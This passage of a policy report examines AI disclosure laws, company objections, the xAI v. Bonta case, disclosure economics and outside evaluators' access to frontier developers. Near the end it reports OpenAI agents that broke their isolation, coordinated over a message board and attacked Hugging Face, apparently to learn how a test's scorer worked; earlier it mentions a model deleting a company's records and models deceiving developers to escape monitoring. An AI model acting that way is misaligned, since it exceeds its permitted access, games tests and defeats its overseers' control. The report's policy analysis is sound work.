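Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. A year later Anthropic endorsed its successor, SB 53, because the new bill relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates". The company said it would still have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws.

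### Google and Meta on the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

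Only the trade secrets complaint has anything to do with what outsiders know, and Google's worry there was that outsiders would learn too much.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI has made the most detailed objection to a disclosure rule, in a federal lawsuit against California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level summary of the data behind it, covering at least 12 topics. PPC Land (2026) lists them from the court's order. They include:

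- who supplied or owns the datasets, and how they serve the system's purpose;
- how many data points there are, for which a range will sometimes do, and of what types;
- whether the data include copyrighted, purchased or licensed material, or personal information;
- how the developer cleaned the data, when it collected them and when it first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data.

The law covers models released since 2022 and exempts a few uses, such as national defence. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls it modest on its face. The law doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. It also has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's general unfair competition law.

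xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that the law required more than this, and that saying more would give its secrets away. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement until the case is over. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

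xAI's first claim was that California was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property, and xAI said its secret was information about its training datasets. It conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap but maintained that the differences matter competitively. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but he found the complaint too abstract. xAI hadn't alleged that it used any unusual dataset, that its datasets were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts can receive such details under seal, so xAI could have provided them without making them public.

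xAI's second claim was that the law compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Courts usually apply their strictest test to a law that makes a company communicate directly with the public, but are more lenient with commercial speech. Bernal thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it helps people choose between competing products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which isn't enough for an injunction.

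xAI also argued here that no consumer could usefully judge a model from information about its training data. Bernal thought this strained credulity. It is the nearest that any of these objections comes to saying that outsiders lack the skill to use what a company knows, and it fits awkwardly with the claim about trade secrets. If the information would help a rival, someone with a rival's training can use it, and a regulator could hire such a person. The two arguments are consistent only if the sole readers who matter are ordinary customers.

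xAI's third claim was that the law was too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty, and found the challenge premature.

The judge denied the injunction on 4 March 2026, but found that xAI had the right to sue, because California had refused to rule out enforcement and xAI had clearly disclosed only as much as it wanted to. The case remained open, so xAI could gather evidence about its own datasets and seek an injunction again, or go to trial.

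xAI's strongest argument may be about timing. Sokhansanj explains that a takings claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information, and the law also covers models released before it existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries under the law and haven't sued. Sokhansanj describes the summaries as general, especially OpenAI's. If the attorney general accepts them, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would reveal more than theirs.

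### Thirteen reasons

These six objections, from five companies, contain 13 separate reasons.

| Ground | Who gave it, and against which rule | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nobody | 0 |
| Withheld information | Google (EU code) and xAI (AB 2013): trade secrets | 2 |
| Cost | Anthropic (SB 1047): burdensome requirements | 1 |
| Open scientific question | Anthropic (SB 1047): nobody has settled best practice | 1 |
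| Law | OpenAI (SB 1047): Congress should act. Anthropic (SB 53): a patchwork of state rules. Google (EU code): departs from copyright law. Meta (EU code): legal uncertainty, and goes beyond the Act. xAI (AB 2013): compelled speech, and vagueness | 7 |
| Competition | OpenAI (SB 1047): innovation, talent and rivalry with China. Google (EU code): slower approvals | 2 |

Nine of the 13 reasons concern law or competition, and none concerns skill. Eric Schmidt has argued in interviews that nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible, but that argument is not among the 13.

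The sample is tiny and consists of well-known disputes, which may not be typical. The sorting is also debatable. Someone could read Anthropic's complaint about inflexible guidance as a polite way of saying that the officials who wrote it wouldn't know when to change it, which would move that reason from the open questions to the skill category.

The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. Lawyers choose grounds that a court will recognise, and the Constitution protects property and speech but offers no remedy against an official who doesn't understand machine learning. A company writing to a senator also has good reason not to call him ignorant. The table lists no objections based on skill, which is therefore weak evidence about what companies privately think, but good evidence that they can fight a rule without such objections.

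### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

By 2026 some of the same companies were publishing their own proposals. Anthropic (2026) released the most detailed, its Advanced AI Framework, in June. The framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its duties concern four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

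Under the proposal, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. They could remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, as long as they noted what kind of information they had removed. An independent evaluator would read the full report, test the developer's most capable models and question the company, then publish a review that includes its view on whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, size or cost.

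This largely answers the objection from trade secrets. But Anthropic says only that the evaluator would receive the full risk report, and doesn't say whether the government agency would. The agency would get detailed security documents on request, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of their discovery.

Anthropic's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It includes theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The breaches that Anthropic discovered in its own test records a month later probably would not have qualified. In the worst one, a model deleted a company's records, which is serious for that company but far from catastrophic.

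Anthropic suggests several possible safeguards against regulatory overreach. Under one of them, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. An agency with few experts could run such a system, but it would depend heavily on the evaluators.

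Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It therefore wants public or pooled funding for evaluators and hopes a government agency could eventually do the work itself.

### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of several developers called for limits on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a mechanism for pacing the whole frontier. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. They also quote Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying "there is no path forward without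 regulation."

Amodei now asks officials to do much more than he did in June. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds, decide which safety measures a model must have before crossing them, and block the training or use of models that lack them. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the federal standards body, for this role. His June proposal mostly asked officials to check whether companies had done what the law required, which is easier than setting thresholds in advance.

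In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they favour perplexity as a shared measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

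Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which developers already track. The loss of 2.252 that Marin forecast for its run corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.5, as if the model were choosing between nine or ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both test on the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way, and neither has trained on it. An agency could choose a text, keep it secret and run the test without experience of training frontier models.

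It is harder to decide what a developer should have to prove at each threshold. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its admission that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Constantin points out that the founders don't say who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If only developers can interpret the standards, they would be judging their own compliance.

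According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. So developers withhold information from one another as well as from regulators, and a regulator with a legal right to every company's figures could know things about the industry that no single developer does.

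### Whether companies act on their reasons

A company that sincerely believes outsiders lack skill should offer its staff's time, invite officials in and support training, while one worried about secrets should ask to file in confidence. Whether a company does these things can't reveal its motives, but it makes its stated reason more or less believable.

Anthropic does fairly well on both skill and secrecy. When it complained in June about a shortage of competent evaluators, it also offered to answer evaluators' questions and proposed funding more evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. On secrecy, Anthropic asked in some detail for confidential channels, and by November Amodei wanted developers to share key sensitive material with evaluators, regulators or both.

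Anthropic has been less open in practice than in its proposals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that evaluators at the big developers have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its own use. Amodei himself acknowledged the weakness of voluntary reports in September, in a line quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026): "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

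xAI's conduct is harder to read. AB 2013 provides only for publication, and a court can't add a confidential channel to a statute, so a lawsuit was a poor place to ask for one. California's SB 53 does let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. If xAI objects to AB 2013 only because its rivals could read the summary, it should have no difficulty with a law that sends the same facts to an authority in confidence.

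A company that objects to state rules because Congress should act ought to support a strong federal law when one is proposed. OpenAI's record is mixed. Nine months after its letter on SB 1047, Altman told the Senate that the federal standards body wasn't needed to develop AI standards. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column, reports that by June 2026 the company was proposing a national regime with CAISI as the main institution. The column doubts that CAISI could be independent of the industry.

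Anthropic has become more accepting of state laws. In 2025 it worried that they would create a patchwork. In June 2026 it argued that Congress should not override them unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be "free to go further in most areas". The patchwork therefore can't have been a decisive objection.

Anthropic's position on unsettled science also changed. In 2024 it opposed enforcing precautions before any harm had occurred, citing the lack of agreed best practices. Two years later it wanted the government to be able to block a model in advance, although it still called the discipline of evaluating and governing AI "young". It now took the risk more seriously, and said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities. So scientific uncertainty was never enough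 on its own to justify waiting. How much weight it should get depends on how bad the harm could be, and developers have no special authority to decide that weight for everyone else.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has accused Anthropic of it for more than a year. In October 2025 he called its lobbying a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026, a partisan account that sides with him). In August 2026 he attacked pre-release testing of models as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario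 Amodei, had proposed in June to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, and Sacks objected that such agencies take years to approve anything.

On 30 November he made a more specific argument about cost, writing that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 2% for one that takes in $500 million and 200% for one that takes in $5 million, so a rule that applied to all three would protect the largest from competition by the smallest.

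Amodei had already addressed this in a passage of his essay that Hot Air quotes. He wrote that hampering smaller companies "has never been our intent" and that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Anthropic's June proposal supports his claim, since it would exempt a company that earns $5 million, however much compute it used, unless it spent $1 billion on research.

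Hot Air also published a complaint about model legislation that Anthropic reportedly circulated in Congress, which defines a frontier model as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is a tenth of California's threshold and, by the critic's estimate, 1% of what today's largest models use. The published proposal also applies the test of revenue or spending, without which the threshold does look like a way to catch smaller rivals. The lower threshold also catches large developers. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, is above Anthropic's threshold and below California's. Whether the text in Congress keeps the revenue or spending test matters more than the FLOP figure.

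Hot Air's piece is hostile and full of personal insinuation, but another of its charges is harder to answer. It argues that if hardly anyone outside the frontier developers has the expertise to audit them, the auditors will come from a small circle with ties to those companies, above all to Anthropic. Anthropic answers with a list of precautions. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer and would certify their independence. There could also be waiting periods before they took jobs in the industry, a common fund to pay them, and random assignment so that a company can't shop for a lenient one.

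These precautions would do more to address financial conflicts of interest than the shortage of qualified auditors. Waiting periods shrink the pool further, and people who trained at the same few companies may share blind spots even without a financial incentive. A developer that says only insiders understand AI therefore strengthens the case against letting insiders do the auditing.

Sacks worries that capture will produce too much regulation, but other critics worry that it will produce too little. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 described companies setting the agenda, and nine described them managing information, which they can do only because they hold so much information that others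 can't see. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and they took place before developers began asking for binding rules.

The Los Angeles Times column makes a similar complaint about the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors but no government oversight. The column also quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks officials should start from "laws already on the books", including product liability. That would reduce developers' advantage in expertise in one respect, since courts and regulators have decades of experience with those laws.

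Amodei's November proposal asks for government oversight, but some critics find it too weak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

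Both accusations of capture could be partly right, because a company can want rules that are strict for its rivals and convenient for itself. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that Amodei published his essay two weeks after Anthropic's record stock market debut, and quotes him describing the six-week delay to its next model as "very substantial" in a race where companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal waiting period would impose similar delays on Anthropic's American competitors, which gives the company a commercial reason to want the rule, though it would have to obey the rule too.

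## What mandatory disclosure gives a regulator

A developer whose model is safer than its rivals' ought to gain by proving it, and a rival that then stays quiet ought to look worse. If this pressure were strong enough, nobody would need a disclosure law. Economists call this process unraveling, because companies give up their secrecy one at a time. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

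### Three developers with something to prove

Suppose three developers sell equally capable models that differ in safety. Buyers would pay $90 for the safest, $60 for the next and $30 for the least safe. They know these three values, but not which developer sells which model. Publishing test results costs nothing, and anyone can check them, so nobody can lie.

1. If all three stay silent, buyers offer each of them the average, $60.
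2. The safest developer publishes its results and gets $90.
3. Buyers now know that the two silent models are worth $60 and $30, so they offer $45 for either. The middle developer publishes and gets $60.
4. Only the least safe developer is still silent. Buyers work out why and offer it $30, which is all it would get by publishing.

Every company except the worst has disclosed, so buyers know all three values without any law. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, explain that on this reasoning a government mandate would be a needless expense, but they list eight assumptions behind it, and several fail for AI.

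Disclosure has to be free, for instance. Suppose publishing costs each developer $20, because rivals learn from the results and lawyers quote them in court. The safest developer still publishes, since it clears $70 by publishing and would get $45 by staying silent. The middle one would clear $40 by publishing and get $45 by staying silent along with the worst, so it may well stay silent. But if buyers already assume the worst of any silent company, they will offer the middle developer only $30 for staying silent, and it will publish. Both outcomes are stable. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that, in general, costs rule out full disclosure only when publishing would leave some company worse off than admitting to the worst possible result. Here the cost would have to exceed $30.

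Companies also have to know their own quality, and buyers have to know that they do. Suppose there are six developers, three of which never ran the safety test, while the others scored 90, 60 and 30. Each score is also the model's value in dollars, and an untested model is worth $60 on average. The developers that scored 90 and 60 publish, but the one that scored 30 stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from the three that never ran the test. They offer each of the four silent developers (3 × 60 + 30) ÷ 4, or $52.50, so the worst developer gains $22.50 by not publishing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that this happens because nobody can prove a lack of evidence. A developer that has never searched its old transcripts for break-ins looks the same to outsiders as one that searched, found some and said nothing.

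Buyers with only a few options may not reward small differences between models. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a receiver with only a few possible actions. If a customer will subscribe to any model she expects to be worth at least $40, all three developers in the first example can stay silent and still make the sale, because their models are worth $60 on average.

Of the assumptions, the one that buyers will pay for every improvement in quality probably fails most badly for AI. A customer who wants help with her code gains little from a model's refusal to help somebody else make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. Companies may also prefer that nobody discusses the harm their industry's products do. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason no cigarette maker wanted to publish evidence of long-term harm, even if its own brand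 was less harmful than others.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can advertise their best benchmark scores and under-report limitations and safety risks. It compares this with food labelling, where makers of healthier products volunteered nutritional facts but other makers often didn't until the law required it.

### Skill that a company can't prove on paper

Unraveling also depends on companies being able to prove their claims. A developer can prove that its filter catches 95% of a given set of dangerous requests by publishing the set and the results, but it can't prove in writing that its testers can sense when a model is capable of more than it has shown. A company with mediocre testers could make the same claim as one with excellent testers, so buyers and officials learn nothing from the claim or its absence.

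Competition therefore gives companies some reason to reveal facts but hardly any way to reveal skill. A disclosure law has the same limitation. To learn which testers are better, someone would have to watch them work, or give two teams the same model and compare what they find.

### The case against compulsion

Mandatory disclosure can also do harm. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical result that if companies keep quiet only because disclosure is expensive, a mandate makes them disclose more than is worthwhile for society. A mandate can also discourage research, since a drug company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies. And companies may improve only what they have to report. When New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on surgeons and hospitals, doctors had a reason to avoid the sickest patients, who would worsen their figures. A developer that had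 to publish its score on one safety test could train for that test and neglect the rest.

A law can reduce some of these problems by specifying different recipients for different facts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the design, compute and data of current and upcoming training runs to governments alone. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only those that contribute reports themselves. The paper, some of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, admits that the boundary between the two groups of facts is hard to draw. For example, a new method of making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial improvement.

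They also say that before a government can use the reports, it needs secure storage, staff who can understand and analyse the material, legal power to act on it, and independence from the industry. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow, and they expect that to take significant time and talent.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). The European duties in the table come from the voluntary code of practice. The table relies mainly on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which describes the three regimes as they stood in January 2026.

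| What a developer must do | California | New York | European Union (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how it manages severe risks | Publish a framework, review it yearly, post material changes within 30 days | Same | Give the authorities a framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description" |
| Report on a new model | Publish a report before releasing it | Same | Give the authorities a detailed report when it puts the model on the market |
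| Report on internal use | Send a confidential summary every quarter | Same | Cover it in the framework |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | At any stage of the model's life |

California's heavier duties, including the framework and the quarterly summary, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The summaries and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The European Commission's AI Office handles the European documents. The Commission can also request further documents, and on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines.

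California also requires large developers to let staff who work on the risk of serious incidents raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and to update them every month on the investigation. New York's act has no equivalent.

The public has learned little from these filings so far. New York will not receive its first quarterly summaries until 2027. California's summaries are confidential, and the state's first anonymized annual digest of incident reports isn't due until 2027. People learned about the 2026 breaches mostly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts, journalists and Australia's prime minister.

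### How chemical companies used confidentiality

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it made a new chemical, but could decide for itself which parts of the notice to mark as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that about 95% of these notices contained something marked confidential. The EPA could challenge a claim but rarely had the staff, so a company lost little by claiming too much.

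The act did not let companies hide health and safety studies, but they could often hide the name of the chemical, and a study of an unnamed substance is little use to someone who lives near the factory. State officials could not see the confidential parts either. The 95% figure counts every notice with at least one confidentiality claim, so it doesn't show how many claims were unjustified. Some may have been justified, since a chemical's identity can be a real trade secret.

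In 2016 Congress began requiring companies to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. It also required the agency to review nearly all claims to keep a chemical's identity secret and at least a quarter of the others. Most claims now lapse after ten years unless the company renews them.

SB 53 resembles the older version of the chemical law in some ways. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But nobody in the state government has to check a sample of the redactions. California's officials may be worse off than the chemical regulators were, because those regulators held the complete notices, while an AI developer keeps the unredacted framework. Lawmakers could copy the 2016 reforms without knowing anything about AI, though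 an official would need some technical training to tell whether a particular redaction protects a secret.

### Companies and systems that a regulator doesn't know about

A regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. When a company sells a model, officials can learn about it from customers, journalists and competitors, even if the company tells them nothing. They have none of these sources for a model that only employees use. *Internal Deployment Gaps* explains that such models matter because companies often run them with fewer safeguards and can let them change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

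The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, far more than California or New York can demand. But the department would first have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's main penalty applies only when a company releases a model without complying. A developer could use a powerful system internally for years, in breach of the law, until an employee reported it or the company put it on sale.

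New York's register will show officials which companies to ask, but not what systems those companies run. The EU's AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, which helps as long as the provider counts its compute honestly.

Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company depends on its work. Extensive use may have no clear starting point, because engineers try the model on a few tasks, connect it to more tools and gradually come to rely on it.

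In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers.

Such a rule would mostly cover withheld information, because companies keep logs of what their AI systems do. The hard part is choosing what to measure. *Internal Deployment Gaps* cites a statement by Dario Amodei that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's code. Yet by Anthropic's later measure, Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026. Both figures can be true, even though they come from nearly the same time, because a model can write most of the code while people decide what to build.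 If a regulator asked only how much of the work AI does, a company could give either figure. A legislator could avoid this by requiring several measures with fixed definitions and by asking which systems may start a training run without a person's approval.

### What a summary leaves out

The quarterly documents in California and New York are summaries. Neither state automatically gets the test results, methods or raw logs behind them, and neither law gives officials a technical means of checking that a summary is accurate. An official would learn almost nothing from "We assessed internal use and found the risk to be low." A useful summary would include how many tests staff ran, how many attempts they made and what went wrong.

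A summary can also be out of date. *Internal Deployment Gaps* gives the example of a system that staff assess in January and then change every day in February, training it further on the company's own data and giving it access to more tools. Each change may be too small to count as material, and the company decides what is material. By March the system may have capabilities that nobody has assessed. The European code requires developers to update their reports on marketed models when capabilities change materially, for instance after a model gains access to more tools. But the developer still judges whether a change undermines its earlier case for safety.

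The European framework requires even less disclosure about a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. The detailed report is due only when the company puts the model on the market. Under the AI Act, a model may count as on the market once the company builds it into a system it uses internally. Until a regulator or court confirms this reading, European officials may learn about the company's general policy and any accidents, but nothing about the model's abilities before an accident.

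### Asking the right question and understanding the answer

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, assesses disclosure as one of four common proposals for regulating AI. They see an advantage in it for officials who lack expertise, because an agency can order companies to disclose whatever is "relevant" or "material" without understanding how a language model works. Writing a detailed safety standard requires that understanding from the start. Disclosure also needs less political agreement. People who disagree about whether the police should use facial recognition may still agree that the police should disclose when they use it.

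That advantage shrinks once the agency wants useful answers, because someone has to know what to ask for. The American government had this problem when it tried to list its own uses of AI. Before agencies had to report, a team of about 30 Stanford students needed more than a year to compile such an inventory. A 2020 executive order then required agencies to publish their own lists, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI. These agencies were reporting to their own government and had no trade secrets to protect from competitors, so a company that does have them would probably read a vague definition at least as narrowly.

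A developer can't disclose what it doesn't know. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can list all of a model's effects in advance, or explain why it gave a particular answer. Even accurate information about how a company built a model may not predict what the model does. Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific writing, but the model still produced convincing false statements. Test results are therefore more informative, if someone can check them. Officials stopped random checks of American food labels decades ago, and by 1994 the accuracy of about 500,000 labels depended largely on the companies that printed them.

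Guha and colleagues draw on research that finds that disclosure works best when readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. Company accounts in the United States nearly meet these conditions, because analysts explain them to ordinary investors and shareholders can sue over false statements. AI safety reports have few such readers. A specialised government office could do the analysts' job, but ordinary customers could not, whatever a company published.

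Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain why AI regulators depend more on information from companies than other regulators do. A car regulator can test the finished car without visiting the design office. A government or university can't afford to train its own copy of a frontier model, and smaller models don't behave like large ones, so AI regulators also need to know what data and methods the company used. Yet governments haven't decided what they require of AI companies, which makes it harder to justify demands for information. Hadfield and Koh also warn that AI companies may manipulate what they share, as banks have gamed the stress tests that check whether they could survive a crisis.

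### Know-how that doesn't survive the filing

Sharper questions, registers and spot checks could in principle fix all these problems, but disclosure has a limit that better drafting can't remove. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that "some tacit knowledge may be difficult to convey even with information sharing requirements". The remark appears in a table of conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules, and they don't say which knowledge they mean. It is still the strongest objection to relying on disclosure, because it applies even if every developer reports honestly and in full. How much it matters depends on what the official is trying to do.

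**Setting a rule.** The objection has most force here, although many rules need no unwritten skill. An official who has never trained a model can require companies to report a break-in within 72 hours. But to write a rule on how testers should draw out a model's full ability, she would have to know which techniques are worth requiring and when a tester has tried hard enough. Filings can help her over time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator with no power to punish could still collect safety cases, learn from them what the best developers do, and use that to write rules for less advanced models. This would work less well for companies at the frontier, which would have moved on by then.

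**Judging compliance.** The objection has some force here. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample safety case arguing that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It allows for a year of better prompting and software tools, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the compute spent on pretraining. If improvements exceed those allowances, the developer must write a new case. An official can use compute records to check the amount of additional training. Judging whether a year of better tools could make a harmless model dangerous is much harder, and someone who has spent months trying to get more out of such models will do it better.

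Disclosure can partly make up for that lack of experience. If the developer made the same kind of forecast about last year's model, the official can compare it with what outsiders later got that model to do. Suppose the developer allowed for a 10-point rise on a test of dangerous biology and outsiders raised the score by 25. She can conclude that this year's allowance should be larger, even without a feel for models. This works only if the developer keeps using comparable tests, and a single comparison could mislead her.

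Safety cases may also give officials a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues report that critics in other industries have made this complaint, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Officials who only review companies' arguments may develop less expertise than officials who have to write the rules.

The objection is weakest when a regulator is investigating a failure. Dates, commands, affected systems and the time when staff first noticed are all facts that developers can hand over if they kept the logs. Incident deadlines would have made a difference in the Medicare case if a similar law had applied. OpenAI took 29 days after logging the breach to tell the Australian agency, while California's deadline is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours.

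Finding out why a model acted as it did is hard, as Anthropic learned from its own breaches. To check the company's explanation, an investigator would need the models as well as the reports. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while the incident reports in California and New York give regulators only what the company writes.

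## What outsiders can do once they are given inside access

A few people who don't train frontier models have now worked inside the companies that do, with access to logs, code and staff. If they judged the models well with that access, they had mostly lacked information the companies withheld, but if they still struggled, they probably lacked skill. There are few such cases, and the developers chose the visitors and set most of the terms.

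### Tests before release and reviews of risk reports

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only send requests to a model through its programming interface, which is little more access than a paying customer has. Some government bodies get more, including the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, which have examined models before release. In a small but growing number of projects, government testers have also read internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

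Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. Officials therefore found faults that the developers had missed or not yet dealt with. They may not have found most of them, and developers can strongly influence when such tests happen, what they cover and what the testers publish.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that reviews developers' arguments as well as their models. Brundage and colleagues count its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might secretly work against people, among the first real audits of a frontier developer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR later questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. An outsider can evidently find weak steps in a developer's argument without being able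 to build the model, but she still relies on evidence that the developer collected.

Outside reviewers sometimes know more than the developer about the subject under review. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Assessing that chapter depends more on a biologist's judgement than on a model builder's.

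### Six days inside OpenAI

The most detailed case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there.

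OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. The investigators could ask for more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

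OpenAI's early account, as reported by The Decoder, was that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within weeks, outsiders had revised the developer's account of its own model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis.

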